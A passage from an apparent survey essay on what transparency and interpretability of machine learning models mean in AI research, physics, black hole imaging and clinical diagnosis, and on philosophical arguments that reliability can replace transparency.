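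The two senses overlap a little, because a reader who can tell which claims came from the document has learned something about how the answer arose. However, Luo and colleagues scored whether the text makes its sources clear, and didn't check inside the models whether those sources had shaped the answer. A model could attribute a claim to its training when it had copied the claim from the document.

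Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, use the same phrase for a model's ability to communicate its own uncertainty. On their view, a model that confidently invents a fact fails to be epistemically transparent because it gives no sign that it might be wrong. They measure this with the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. If an answer has *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, its overall confidence is

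(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*.

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an average log-probability of about −0.61, compared with about −0.11 for three tokens with probability 0.9. Lucas and colleagues built software that displays such numbers so that people who don't program can see which words the model gave the lowest probabilities.

The probability a language model gives a word is a fact about how the model produced the text. It directly measures how strongly the model favoured one wording over others, not how likely a claim is to be true. A model might divide its probability evenly between "doctor" and "physician", and so appear unsure, even though the two words make the same claim. It might also give a high probability to a common misconception.

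Lucas and colleagues treat tracing claims to documents as a separate matter, which they call factual transparency. In their scheme, explicit attribution, which Luo and colleagues count as epistemic transparency, would fit better under factual transparency. Even so, both groups want users to be able to judge when to rely on an answer. They may be measuring one concept in two ways or using two concepts with a common purpose, and we can't tell which from the shared phrase.

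Lucas and colleagues hold that transparency is always transparency for someone. Tomsett and colleagues held a similar view of interpretability, but Lucas and colleagues reached theirs from research on how people use software.

### When several agents work together

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, and companies increasingly combine several agents that pass work to one another. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built such systems. Eight had technical jobs, and the others worked in roles such as product management and design.

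The interviewees' views of transparency varied widely. One wanted users to know what a system can't do. Another wanted developers to be able to see at every moment what each agent is working on and what information it has. A third wanted a log of what the agents had looked up, how they chose their tools and how they influenced one another. Others talked about diagrams of the agents' conversations, open code that lets outsiders reproduce results, or records for auditors.

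The "catch-22" in the title came from an interviewee who thought that businesses need transparency to trust such systems in the long run, but that early customers mainly want proof that the systems work. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency only after something goes wrong.

Naik and colleagues conclude that transparency takes different forms for developers, users and those responsible for governance. They add that these forms can conflict, because the detail that helps a developer may overwhelm a user, and a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor needs.

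The interviews don't establish that builders have several concepts of transparency. A log is a means of achieving transparency, finding faults is a reason for wanting it, and the messages between agents are something to be transparent about, so people who gave these answers may not have disagreed. Most of what the builders said fits the formula that Hayes and colleagues proposed, in which transparency is of something, for an audience and for a purpose. But the formula is so broad that this fit is only weak evidence for a shared concept. All 13 builders interviewed also worked for the same company, so builders elsewhere might have given other answers.

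A definition also has to allow for multi-agent systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explaining a single model may not be enough to explain a group of interacting agents, much as studying one bird may not explain a flock. Suppose a clinic has one agent that runs the lesion classifier and another that writes referral letters. The classifier gives a mole a score of 0.6, meaning a 60% chance of melanoma, but the second agent treats any score above 0.5 as a confirmed diagnosis. Someone could understand the classifier completely and still not know why the letter says the patient has cancer.

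## How scientists who use machine learning set their criteria

AI researchers often study a model for its own sake, but physicists mostly use models to learn about something else, such as galaxies or colliding particles. Physicists therefore also ask how a model's behaviour fits with what they already know about the world. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, call this concern explainability and distinguish it from interpretability. Interpretability is about a model's structure, and whether people can understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from input to output. Explainability is about the model's scientific content, and whether people can connect what they have understood to existing knowledge.

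### Structure and scientific content

Newton's law of gravity is both interpretable and explainable. Its form is so simple that physicists can predict closed orbits from it without knowing how strong gravity is, and its one constant has a clear meaning, the strength of gravity. The usual formulas for dark matter halos, the clouds of invisible matter around galaxies, are interpretable but not fully explainable. Astronomers know how each parameter changes the density of the halo, but they can't explain why halos have this shape. Models of how quarks combine into larger particles also contain parameters that physicists can't derive from basic theory.

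Scientists built these models without machine learning, which supports Gambhir and colleagues' main claim that machine-learned models are no different from classical ones "except in size". Both are functions with parameters fitted to data, so the same questions apply to both.

Gambhir and colleagues hold that a model generally can't be explainable without being at least partly interpretable, because people have to identify something in the model before they can relate it to physics. But a little interpretability may be enough. For example, if a detailed simulation of a particle detector takes a minute for each collision, physicists might train a surrogate, a network that gives nearly the same answers in a thousandth of a second. Gambhir and colleagues allow the surrogate to remain largely a black box, because the original simulation already contains the physics. However, its users must know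 when it works and when it fails, and be able to relate this to the physics. They can learn when it fails by testing it with noisy inputs, for example, or at extreme energies.

Scientists can't explain the lesion classifier this way, because nobody has a detailed simulation of melanoma for it to approximate. Biopsies can show how often its scores are right, but not why the features it responds to are connected with cancer.

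A look-up table, which stores every measurement and returns the stored value for each query, is at the other extreme. It works like a phone book and is just as easy to understand, but Gambhir and colleagues call it maximally unexplainable because it fits its own data perfectly and predicts nothing else.

Gambhir and colleagues classify proprietary language models and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as neither interpretable nor explainable. They count access, released code and documentation as part of interpretability, so a model can fail their test because a company keeps it secret. Creel had deliberately left secrecy out of her definition.

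Some of Gambhir and colleagues' examples suggest that size isn't the only difference between classical and machine-learned models. They describe a detailed cosmological simulation based on Newtonian gravity as fully explainable, although it requires an enormous amount of calculation, so by "size" they must mean something like the number of parameters fitted to data. Another difference is that a simulation's variables have meanings from the start, unlike a network's weights. Gambhir and colleagues treat such meanings as a consequence of a model's being interpretable or explainable, but in a simulation the meanings usually come first. Greif would instead attribute the difference between the two kinds of model to the modellers' purposes.

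Gambhir and colleagues also recommend an "intervention plan", which says in advance what researchers will do with an interpretation. Suppose a program that searches for formulas returns the following for the gravitational energy of two masses:

*V*(*r*) = −*GMm*/*r* + α/*r*³.

Newton would have recognised the first term but not the second. He could have blamed the program's way of choosing formulas, trusted the program less, or concluded that his theory was incomplete. Researchers who choose among these responses only after seeing the result can easily talk themselves into the one they prefer. If no result would change what they do, they may not need an interpretation.

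This advice would help with the schemas that leave a blank for the user's purpose. A dermatologist could fill in the blank with "If the score depends on ink, I'll ignore it for marked lesions." That makes it fairly clear that the dermatologist needs to find out whether the score depends on ink.

The tumour biologist wants to learn from the model, which physicists have rarely managed to do. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish learning physics with machine learning, which has clearly happened, from learning physics from machine learning. In June 2026, they asked whether explainable AI had explained anything new in high-energy physics and answered "not yet". They were more positive about cosmology, where networks designed to be explainable have given new insights into how dark matter halos form.

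### Short equations

Some researchers avoid large networks and use programs that search for an equation that fits the data. These programs usually favour sparse equations, which have only a few terms. Rowan and Doostan (2025) tabulated 16 works of this kind in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* and found that all of them associated interpretability with sparsity. Half also associated it with being able to see how an equation behaves over a wide range of inputs, and only two with physical mechanisms. Many of the works never defined interpretability, so Rowan and Doostan had to infer its meaning from context.

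They argue that a short equation can be just as isolated from scientific knowledge as a neural network. In one of their examples, an engineer pushes on the end of a beam with force *F*, measures how far the end moves, *u*, and obtains

*u* = λ<sub>1</sub>*F* − λ<sub>2</sub>*F*².

If λ<sub>1</sub> is 2 and λ<sub>2</sub> is 0.1, the equation implies that increasing the force beyond 10 units makes the beam bend less. The engineer can see that this is absurd and won't trust the equation there. The engineer also recognises the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as the beam stiffening as it bends. But suppose *F* is the hours a student spends studying and *u* is the student's test result compared with the average. The equation is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the two terms represent or where the equation stops being reliable, because the engineer could work these out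 only from prior knowledge of beams.

Another example concerns a substance with concentration *c* in a moving fluid. A program returns

∂*c*/∂*t* + λ<sub>1</sub> ∂*c*/∂*x* − λ<sub>2</sub> ∂²*c*/∂*x*² − λ<sub>3</sub>*c* + λ<sub>4</sub>|∂*c*/∂*x*|*c* = 0.

The first term is the change in concentration over time. The next three describe the fluid carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. Nobody recognises the last term. Rowan and Doostan argue that a rule of rejecting unfamiliar terms as unphysical would also exclude discoveries.

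Rowan and Doostan also cite Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which researchers in this field like to compare with their own results. The laws are short and predict very well, but Kepler didn't know why they held. In Rowan and Doostan's view, the laws became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and his law of gravity.

Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical part of a model they can derive that way. Which principles are basic depends on the field. An engineer may treat the laws of thermodynamics as basic, whereas a statistical physicist derives them from the behaviour of molecules.

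Rowan and Doostan accept one surprising consequence of this definition, that basic principles aren't interpretable. If a program discovered a new basic principle, its result would therefore be uninterpretable. Newton's laws of motion also wouldn't be interpretable where physicists treat them as basic. Gambhir and colleagues, by contrast, use classical physics as their standard example of interpretable models.

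The other consequence is more troubling. Engineers use a strain energy function to describe how much energy a material stores when it deforms. Rowan and Doostan say that this function would be interpretable even as a large neural network, because everyone knows what its output stands for. But if the network had learned a quirk of the machine that stretched the samples, engineers could know what the output was supposed to mean without knowing that the quirk affected it. They would be like a dermatologist who knows that the score stands for the probability of melanoma but doesn't know about the ink.

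Rowan and Doostan's criticism of sparsity is stronger than the criterion they propose to replace it. They still see a use for short equations, because someone may later derive them from more basic principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. It is hard to imagine anyone deriving a network's millions of weights from a physical principle such as the conservation of mass.

### Opacity in a conventional simulation

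If classical models raise the same questions as networks, some of them should be opaque too. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are opaque. The Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world, has imaged this black hole. Scientists work out its physical properties by comparing the observations with simulations of hot plasma in very strong gravity.

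In 2022 the telescope's scientists tested many such simulations against 11 observational constraints, such as the size of the source and how much its brightness varies. No standard model passed all 11 tests. Six models with less common assumptions passed them all at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists ran it longer.

The scientists don't know why. The models probably leave out some of the physics, but the scientists may also have measured or applied one of the constraints wrongly, or the simulations may predict it badly for numerical reasons. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because scientists can't tell which features account for their successes and failures. They take this idea from Winsberg's work on climate models. The 2022 analysis didn't use machine learning.

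Some of this may be ordinary uncertainty, since even a fully transparent simulation wouldn't show whether a telescope had measured something correctly. But a transparent simulation would let scientists trace how each assumption affects the results. They can't do that here, so at least part of the problem is opacity.

Machine learning can inherit this problem. The PRIMO method sharpens images of black holes using patterns it learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulations. If the simulations misrepresent a black hole in ways that nobody understands, PRIMO's image of it may be wrong too, even though PRIMO isn't a deep network and Doboszewski and Elder don't consider its learning method especially opaque. They worry less about the black hole in the galaxy M87, because a clear group of simulations reproduces its properties.

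An opaque network can be fairly harmless. Astronomers trained one to find asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, using examples that 11,482 volunteers had helped to identify. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. They didn't need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could look at the images.

Whether a method uses AI is therefore a poor guide to whether its opacity matters, and a definition of transparency need not mention AI. Opacity may still be worse in trained networks than in black hole simulations, because the people who run the simulations at least know what their variables stand for.

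Doboszewski and Elder would let astronomers use opaque methods under certain conditions. The training data should cover a wide range of possibilities, scientists should keep track of possible biases, and they should first test the method in areas they have already explored. When they explore something new, the results should also agree with those of independent methods. A method could meet all of these conditions without anyone understanding it.

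### The same words in physics and AI

Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions match common usage in AI. Most of the specialists Dhaini and colleagues interviewed did use "interpretability" in roughly the same way, but most used "explainability" for explanations of a model's outputs. These specialists would count "The score is high because of these 40 pixels" as an explanation, but it wouldn't meet the physicists' definition because it doesn't connect the model to any knowledge of skin or cancer.

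Doboszewski and Elder use "interpretable" and "explainable" in a third way, which they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. They call a model interpretable if people can understand it from the start, while explainable AI typically builds a second model to imitate a black box. Gambhir and colleagues think people can make a model interpretable or explainable either by design or by analysing the finished model.

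Physicists also disagree with one another about these terms. Rowan and Doostan use "interpretability" for roughly what Gambhir and colleagues call "explainability". *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretation as translating what a model has learned into language people can understand, which could cover both.

The word "mechanism" is even more likely to mislead. When Rowan and Doostan ask for a mechanism, they mean one in the world, such as diffusion. In mechanistic interpretability, the mechanism is inside the network, and Wetzel and colleagues also use "mechanistic" in this sense. Someone could work out every circuit in a network that predicts how smoke spreads without learning why it spreads.

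The term "robustness" causes a similar problem. Doboszewski and Elder call a result robust if independent methods agree on it. They discuss a model that cosmologists trained to estimate how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single galaxy. It was accurate to within about 10%, but only for galaxies from the same set of simulations as its training data. The cosmologists called this a failure of robustness, whereas Doboszewski and Elder call it a failure of transferability.

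These differences in terminology can make two fields seem to disagree when they don't. But some disagreements would remain even if both fields used the same terms. Rowan and Doostan, unlike most AI researchers, would still require a derivation from basic principles.

### What doctors ask of a diagnostic model

Doctors have to decide whether to act on a model's output for a particular patient. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about systems that check chest X-rays for abnormalities. All the radiologists had used such a system daily for four years.

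Both groups thought that transparency for doctors didn't require a full understanding of the algorithm. They wanted to know why a system had flagged something, where in the image it was looking, how confident it was, and what it was bad at. One radiologist warned that the system could mislead doctors about tuberculosis if it lacked context. Another said that radiologists had learned what the system often gets wrong and rechecked those findings, so part of what they knew about its limits came from using it rather than from anything it displayed.

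The study is small, and the interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps and confidence, so it is less surprising that people mentioned them. But *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (2025) found something similar without such prompting. Only three of its 20 participants spontaneously expressed interest in formal explanation methods, such as rankings of the most important features. The clinicians wanted "practical intelligibility", or enough information to use the system safely without unnecessary complexity.

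The explanations doctors ask for may not help them. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested whether explanations helped 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles with a classifier's help. The dermatologists then diagnosed the same images with the classifier's help and explanations, which named features that dermatologists use and showed where the classifier had found them. Their average accuracy, weighting melanomas and harmless moles equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the explanations came second.

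Few developers seem to run such tests. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review of AI for kidney disease, found no study that had thoroughly checked with clinicians whether its model's explanations were accurate, understandable and useful. These models may be explainable in AI researchers' sense, but nobody knows whether they meet the doctors' criterion.

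### Whether the criteria are changing

If practice sets the criteria, they can change when practice changes. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) examined 4.9 million publications that mentioned at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques. In the health and social sciences, simple statistical models such as logistic regression have lost ground since about 2015, while deep learning has grown much faster than the literature as a whole. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that fields which used to require interpretable models increasingly judge models by how well they predict.

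Their data are better evidence of a change in methods than of a change in criteria. Researchers may be using deep learning for new tasks, such as reading scans, for which logistic regression was never much use. The count also relies on titles and abstracts, where authors may not bother to mention a familiar technique. And researchers can change what they do without changing their standard for understanding, as with the new priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Showing that the criteria had changed would require evidence that, for example, journals used to reject opaque models for a purpose for which they now accept them.

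### The criteria side by side

The criteria in this table come from particular authors or small groups of practitioners, so others in the same fields may not share them.

| Field | Criterion | What would count as failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics and cosmology (Gambhir and colleagues) | People can connect the model's behaviour, including its limits, to known physics | A surrogate goes wrong at high energies, and its users don't know this or can't say why |
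| Equation discovery, common practice | The equation has only a few familiar terms | The equation fills a page |
| Equation discovery, proposed replacement (Rowan and Doostan) | Scientists can derive the model from basic principles, or it is an empirical part of a model they can derive | A short equation contains a term that nobody can derive or recognise |
| Black hole simulations (Doboszewski and Elder) | Scientists can tell which features account for the model's successes and failures | Every model fails some test, and nobody knows what to change |
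| Radiology (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong) | Doctors can tell why the system flagged something, how confident it is and what it is bad at | The system flags an X-ray without showing where the problem is, or gives no warning that it often misses tuberculosis |

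## The view that reliability can replace transparency

Some philosophers think that scientists can use opaque models as long as the models usually give correct results, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone found out how it relieves pain. The doctors had good reason to prescribe it because it usually worked. If these philosophers are right, scientists need transparency less often than many of the criteria in their own fields suggest.

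### Reliable processes

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) starts from a sceptical argument. If people can justify a simulation's result only by checking every step that led to it, and nobody can check all the steps, then nobody is justified in believing the result. Mathematicians once faced a similar worry about infinity. Nobody can check every whole number, but a proof by induction can establish something about all of them. Durán and Formanek similarly look for a way to justify a simulation's results without checking every step.

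They find it in process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable machine makes a good espresso, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It holds that a person's belief in a claim about a simulation's results is justified if the belief comes from a reliable simulation.

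Goldman's theory doesn't require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect scientists to give reasons for thinking so, and the reasons must come from sources that are reliable themselves. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. They list four sources:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
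- *Robustness analysis.* Scientists check whether different models give the same result.
- *A history of successes and failures.* Techniques that have worked before deserve more confidence.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and know roughly what results to expect.

To illustrate robustness, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other assumed that people within each area mix evenly. The simulations agreed closely about when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be affected. The scientists could trace this difference to the assumption of even mixing because they knew what each model assumed, so the models were already partly transparent to them.

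### More than accuracy

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as low error rates and good results on unfamiliar data. The second is scientific practice, which includes the expert knowledge and accepted theories that people build into a system. The third is social and covers debate, attempts at replication and checks against what scientists already believe.

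Durán holds that good technical performance isn't enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because its categories have no connection with what researchers know about crime. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, although it was wrong about how the planets move.

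Durán adds that transparency wouldn't have helped Wu and Zhang, because the functions that produced an output can't also justify it. This seems too hasty. If examining the network had shown that it relied on how the photographs were taken, that would have been a good reason to reject it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI could argue roughly this way.

The drug-discovery system BenevolentAI illustrates the social indicators. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could reduce patients' defences against viruses, especially in people with weak immune systems, and the researchers accepted this limit. Durán holds that such debates help establish where a system is reliable and which errors scientists can tolerate.

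### Findings and leads

Scientists don't always need to believe a model's output. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes using an output as a finding, which needs justification, from using it as a lead, which only suggests what to investigate. If scientists follow a lead and establish the result by other means, the model's opacity is "epistemically irrelevant" to whether they are justified in believing it.

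One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected with an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Three geometric quantities turned out to account for most of its success. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, corrected it when they found counterexamples, and proved that for some constant *c*, every knot *K* of a certain class satisfies

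|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* · vol(*K*) · inj(*K*)<sup>−3</sup>.

Here σ is the signature, the slope is a number calculated from the three quantities, and vol and inj are two other geometric measures. The theorem limits the difference between the slope and twice the signature. Anyone who follows the proof can accept the theorem without knowing that a network was involved.

In another example, a network predicted the locations of aftershocks with a score of 0.85, on the same scale as Wu and Zhang's, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could then judge a revised theory by the usual standards of geophysics.

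One could object that the mathematicians made their network more transparent when they found out which inputs mattered. Duede replies that this only saved time, because they could have tried different combinations of inputs instead. But either way they would have learned what the network's predictions depended on, which Zednik would count as an epistemically relevant element. Duede's reply therefore assumes a narrower view than Zednik's of what is relevant.

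The tumour biologist could follow the earthquake scientists' example by comparing the lesion classifier's scores with laboratory measurements, such as how fast the tumour cells divide, and testing any connection by experiment. For the dermatologist, a high score can serve as a lead, because a biopsy will check it. But a low score may mean that nobody takes a biopsy, and the score then serves as a finding.

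Duede is more cautious than Durán about findings, and thinks success on test data usually falls short of what most disciplines require. But in another paper, Duede accepts that scientists can in principle be justified in trusting the reliability of deep-learning models.

### Whom scientists can trust

Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Many philosophers hold that this takes trust, not only reliance. A climber whose rope breaks is disappointed but not betrayed, because only a person can betray someone. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who designed it and do understand it.

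Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that essentially opaque models break this arrangement because nobody understands the whole model well enough to answer for it. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe current practice well, but objects that they explain how scientists can rely on a model without explaining whom they can trust. This matters partly because models can contain value judgements. For example, training might produce a lesion classifier that misses more melanomas on dark skin in exchange for fewer false alarms overall, without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

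Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that scientists' minds are opaque too, even to themselves. If people could take responsibility only for what they fully understand, scientists couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions. Parents take responsibility for a three-year-old's behaviour without knowing what goes on in the child's brain. Peters thinks developers can likewise take responsibility for a model by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it works reliably and follows accepted procedures. They should disclose their design decisions and explain why the model is reliable and suited to its task.

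Koskinen anticipated the comparison with minds. Scientists have to justify their claims publicly, but the justification needn't resemble the thinking that led to the claim. A chemist who dreams of a molecule's structure can still publish evidence for it. An opaque model's output may come without such independent evidence.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) asks what other scientists need to know to trust a finding. A neuroradiologist might support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing out plaques on a brain scan and citing years of training and a good record. If that is enough, an opaque model's developers can offer something similar, such as a highlighted region, a description of the training data and an accuracy figure. If colleagues also need an accurate account of what went on in the neuroradiologist's mind, they can't trust the neuroradiologist either.

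The comparison works well for training and accuracy, but less well for the highlighted region. The plaques are evidence of Alzheimer's regardless of what made the neuroradiologist notice them. A highlighted patch of skin shows, at best, what affected the classifier's score, and somebody still has to judge whether anything there is evidence of melanoma. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that dermatologists often couldn't make that judgment. Peters is right that full transparency is too much to ask, but a particular model may still lack the kind of reasons a good neuroradiologist can give. Peters allows for this by treating trust as a matter of degree and requiring explanations to be faithful enough for the study in question.

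Ortmann, in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen's argument. In a 2020 competition, teams had to predict the shapes of proteins before experimenters published them, and AlphaFold2 predicted most of them with close to experimental accuracy. Ortmann thinks biologists need good evidence that AlphaFold2 is reliable for their task, and trustworthy researchers who tested it properly. They don't need to trust AlphaFold2 itself or find somebody who understands all of it. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and rejects the assumption that such knowledge can't be strongly opaque.

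Ortmann's answer still relies on trust between people, but the people trusted are those who test a model instead of those who understand it. This is convincing for AlphaFold2, because experimenters can measure a protein's shape, and little about a wrong prediction depends on anyone's values. Testing can reveal that a lesion classifier misses more melanomas on dark skin, but only if the testers think to compare skin colours.

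Even AlphaFold2, the best-known example of a reliable opaque model, has limits. RPI (2026) reports that protein-folding tools, including AlphaFold2, often fail to account for the scientific rules of folding, and that the accuracy estimates from every tool tested were too high. The researcher behind these findings recommends checking predictions with physics-based methods. Berkeley Lab similarly describes AlphaFold's predictions as useful hypotheses that experiments should confirm.

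### Control for some scientific goals

Humphreys worried that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti (2026) replies in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that opacity limits scientists' control only for some goals. Control in this sense has two conditions, which can each be met to different degrees. The tracking condition is that what a method does meets standards that scientists in the field accept. The tracing condition is that at least one scientist can follow how the method works in the field's own terms.

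To use a model to explain how a cancer develops, biologists would have to match its parts, and the relations between them, to genes, proteins and other things in the cell. Ratti thinks this is impossible for large models. But if biologists only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. Opacity does not harm tracking in this case. People also keep some control through design choices, such as how to weigh missed tumours against false alarms.

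This fits the difference between the dermatologist and the tumour biologist. However, one of Ratti's own examples of lost control is a network that sorts medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" using non-medical information in the images. People only want this network to sort images, but its opacity still makes the fault hard to anticipate. Opacity can therefore limit control over classification too, unless the tests happen to include cases that expose the fault.

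Ratti also warns that models can change what scientists aim for. If opaque models are good at prediction and bad at explanation, biologists who adopt them may start to value explanation less. According to *Starting at Go*, many scientists are uneasy that AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without yielding general principles like those Newton found behind Kepler's laws. Scientists might need less transparency partly because they have given up goals that required it.

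### Cases unlike those tested

The main objection to relying on a model's record is that it may be weak evidence of how the model will perform on new kinds of cases. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes, models often do very well in training and then fail in real use, because conditions have changed or because they relied on a misleading feature of the data.

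Suppose the lesion classifier is right about 95% of photographs without ink and 50% of those with ink. If a share *q* of a clinic's photographs contain ink, its accuracy there is

0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*.

The classifier is right 94.1% of the time at a clinic where 2% of photographs contain ink, but only 72.5% of the time at a clinic where half do. A test at the first clinic would therefore barely reveal the problem.

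Durán replies that reliability is a tendency to give correct results "across an appropriate range of cases", including cases that haven't yet arisen, and not just a track record. A system can be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded commercially in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark agreed with local doctors' judgements. If a system keeps failing, scientists should stop calling it reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise holds that reliability gives people reasons that later evidence can overturn, and recommends stress tests and public scrutiny to find such evidence.

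This reply shows that reliabilists needn't assume the future will resemble the past, but someone still has to choose the appropriate range of cases. Reliabilism in general faces this difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. The lesion classifier has one success rate for all photographs, another for those with ink and a third for those from a particular clinic, and the theory doesn't determine which rate should justify a belief about this patient. Humphreys also pointed out that errors too rare to affect the overall rate can still be serious.

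When a doctor and a model disagree, computational reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that this doesn't currently resolve the disagreement. A dermatologist who sees ink in a photograph may have good reason to overrule a classifier that is more accurate on average, but only if they know that ink affects the score.

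### Whether testing replaces transparency or provides it

Reliabilists can correctly point out that researchers can learn about the ink without looking inside the network, by digitally adding ink to 1,000 photographs and recording how the scores change. But the dermatologist who reads the results now knows something that Zednik counts as epistemically relevant, so by Zednik's definition the test has made the classifier more transparent. Durán's definition requires showing how the algorithm got from input to output, so by that definition the test has justified people's reliance on the classifier without making it transparent. Zednik and Durán could agree about every fact of the case and still disagree about whether the dermatologist needed transparency.

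Durán and Formanek revise Humphreys's definition so that only the steps that justify a result count as relevant, which raises a similar difficulty. If a set of tests justifies a simulation's result, the tests are the relevant steps, and scientists can usually check those. The simulation would no longer be opaque, even though nobody could follow its calculations. But Durán and Formanek say that scientists can accept opacity and still have knowledge, which makes sense only if the calculations remain relevant in some way.

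The other disputes also depend on what counts as relevant. Koskinen counts the value judgements inside a model as relevant, and concludes that nobody knows enough to take responsibility for the model. Peters asks for design decisions and evidence of reliability, which developers can disclose. Ratti holds that biologists who want to explain cancer need to know about relations inside the model that biologists who only sort tumours can ignore. None of them can show how much transparency science needs without saying what transparency is.

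A definition of transparency also has to include something that people can lack without doing their job any worse. Doctors in 1950 knew what aspirin did, at what dose and with what risks, which was enough to prescribe it. If only what a person needs for their purpose counted as relevant, aspirin would have been fully transparent to them. It seems more accurate to say that they could prescribe it well without understanding how it worked.

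## The points on which the views disagree

### Whether a schema counts as a definition

The schema "transparent to user A for purpose P" can stay the same while the answers vary depending on the user and purpose, as with "poisonous". But a definition should also help people find the answers. For example, drivers who know that a car uses 6 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres can work out that it needs 18 litres for 300 kilometres, without already knowing how much fuel is enough.

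The schema does not help the tumour biologist in this way, because somebody still has to judge whether the biologist has enough information. The equation that Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2025 is closer to the fuel formula, because once someone has specified the user's rule and the translation, anyone can in principle work out whether the equation holds. A schema therefore defines transparency only to the extent that its fixed part determines an answer from independent facts.

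Someone who favours practice can reply that no formula could do this for the biologist, because people set the standard for "enough information", whereas a car's fuel consumption is a physical fact. Negligence law similarly requires reasonable care, and courts often decide what is reasonable by looking at what others in the same trade do. On this view, the schema is easy to provide, and its content comes from the practice of the trade.

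But courts can also overrule a trade's customs. In March 1928 two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Working radios would have warned the crews, but few owners of coastal tugs supplied them. In 1932 an American appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The judges treated the trade's habits as evidence of what was reasonable, but not as conclusive. They could reach their decision because they knew what the precaution was for.

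The same reasoning applies to the dermatologist. If the purpose is to notice misleading scores, researchers could discover that dermatologists everywhere have too little information to do so, whatever the dermatologists think. The reasoning doesn't apply to the tumour biologist, whose purpose is simply to understand. Here the schema requires either a general account of understanding, such as Hills's or de Regt's, or a community's standards, so the case for practice is strongest for this example.

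### Whether a whole community can be wrong

If a community's standards define transparency, it is hard to see how the community could be mistaken about whether its own models are transparent. But something like this mistake seems to have happened with saliency maps, heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered to a classifier.

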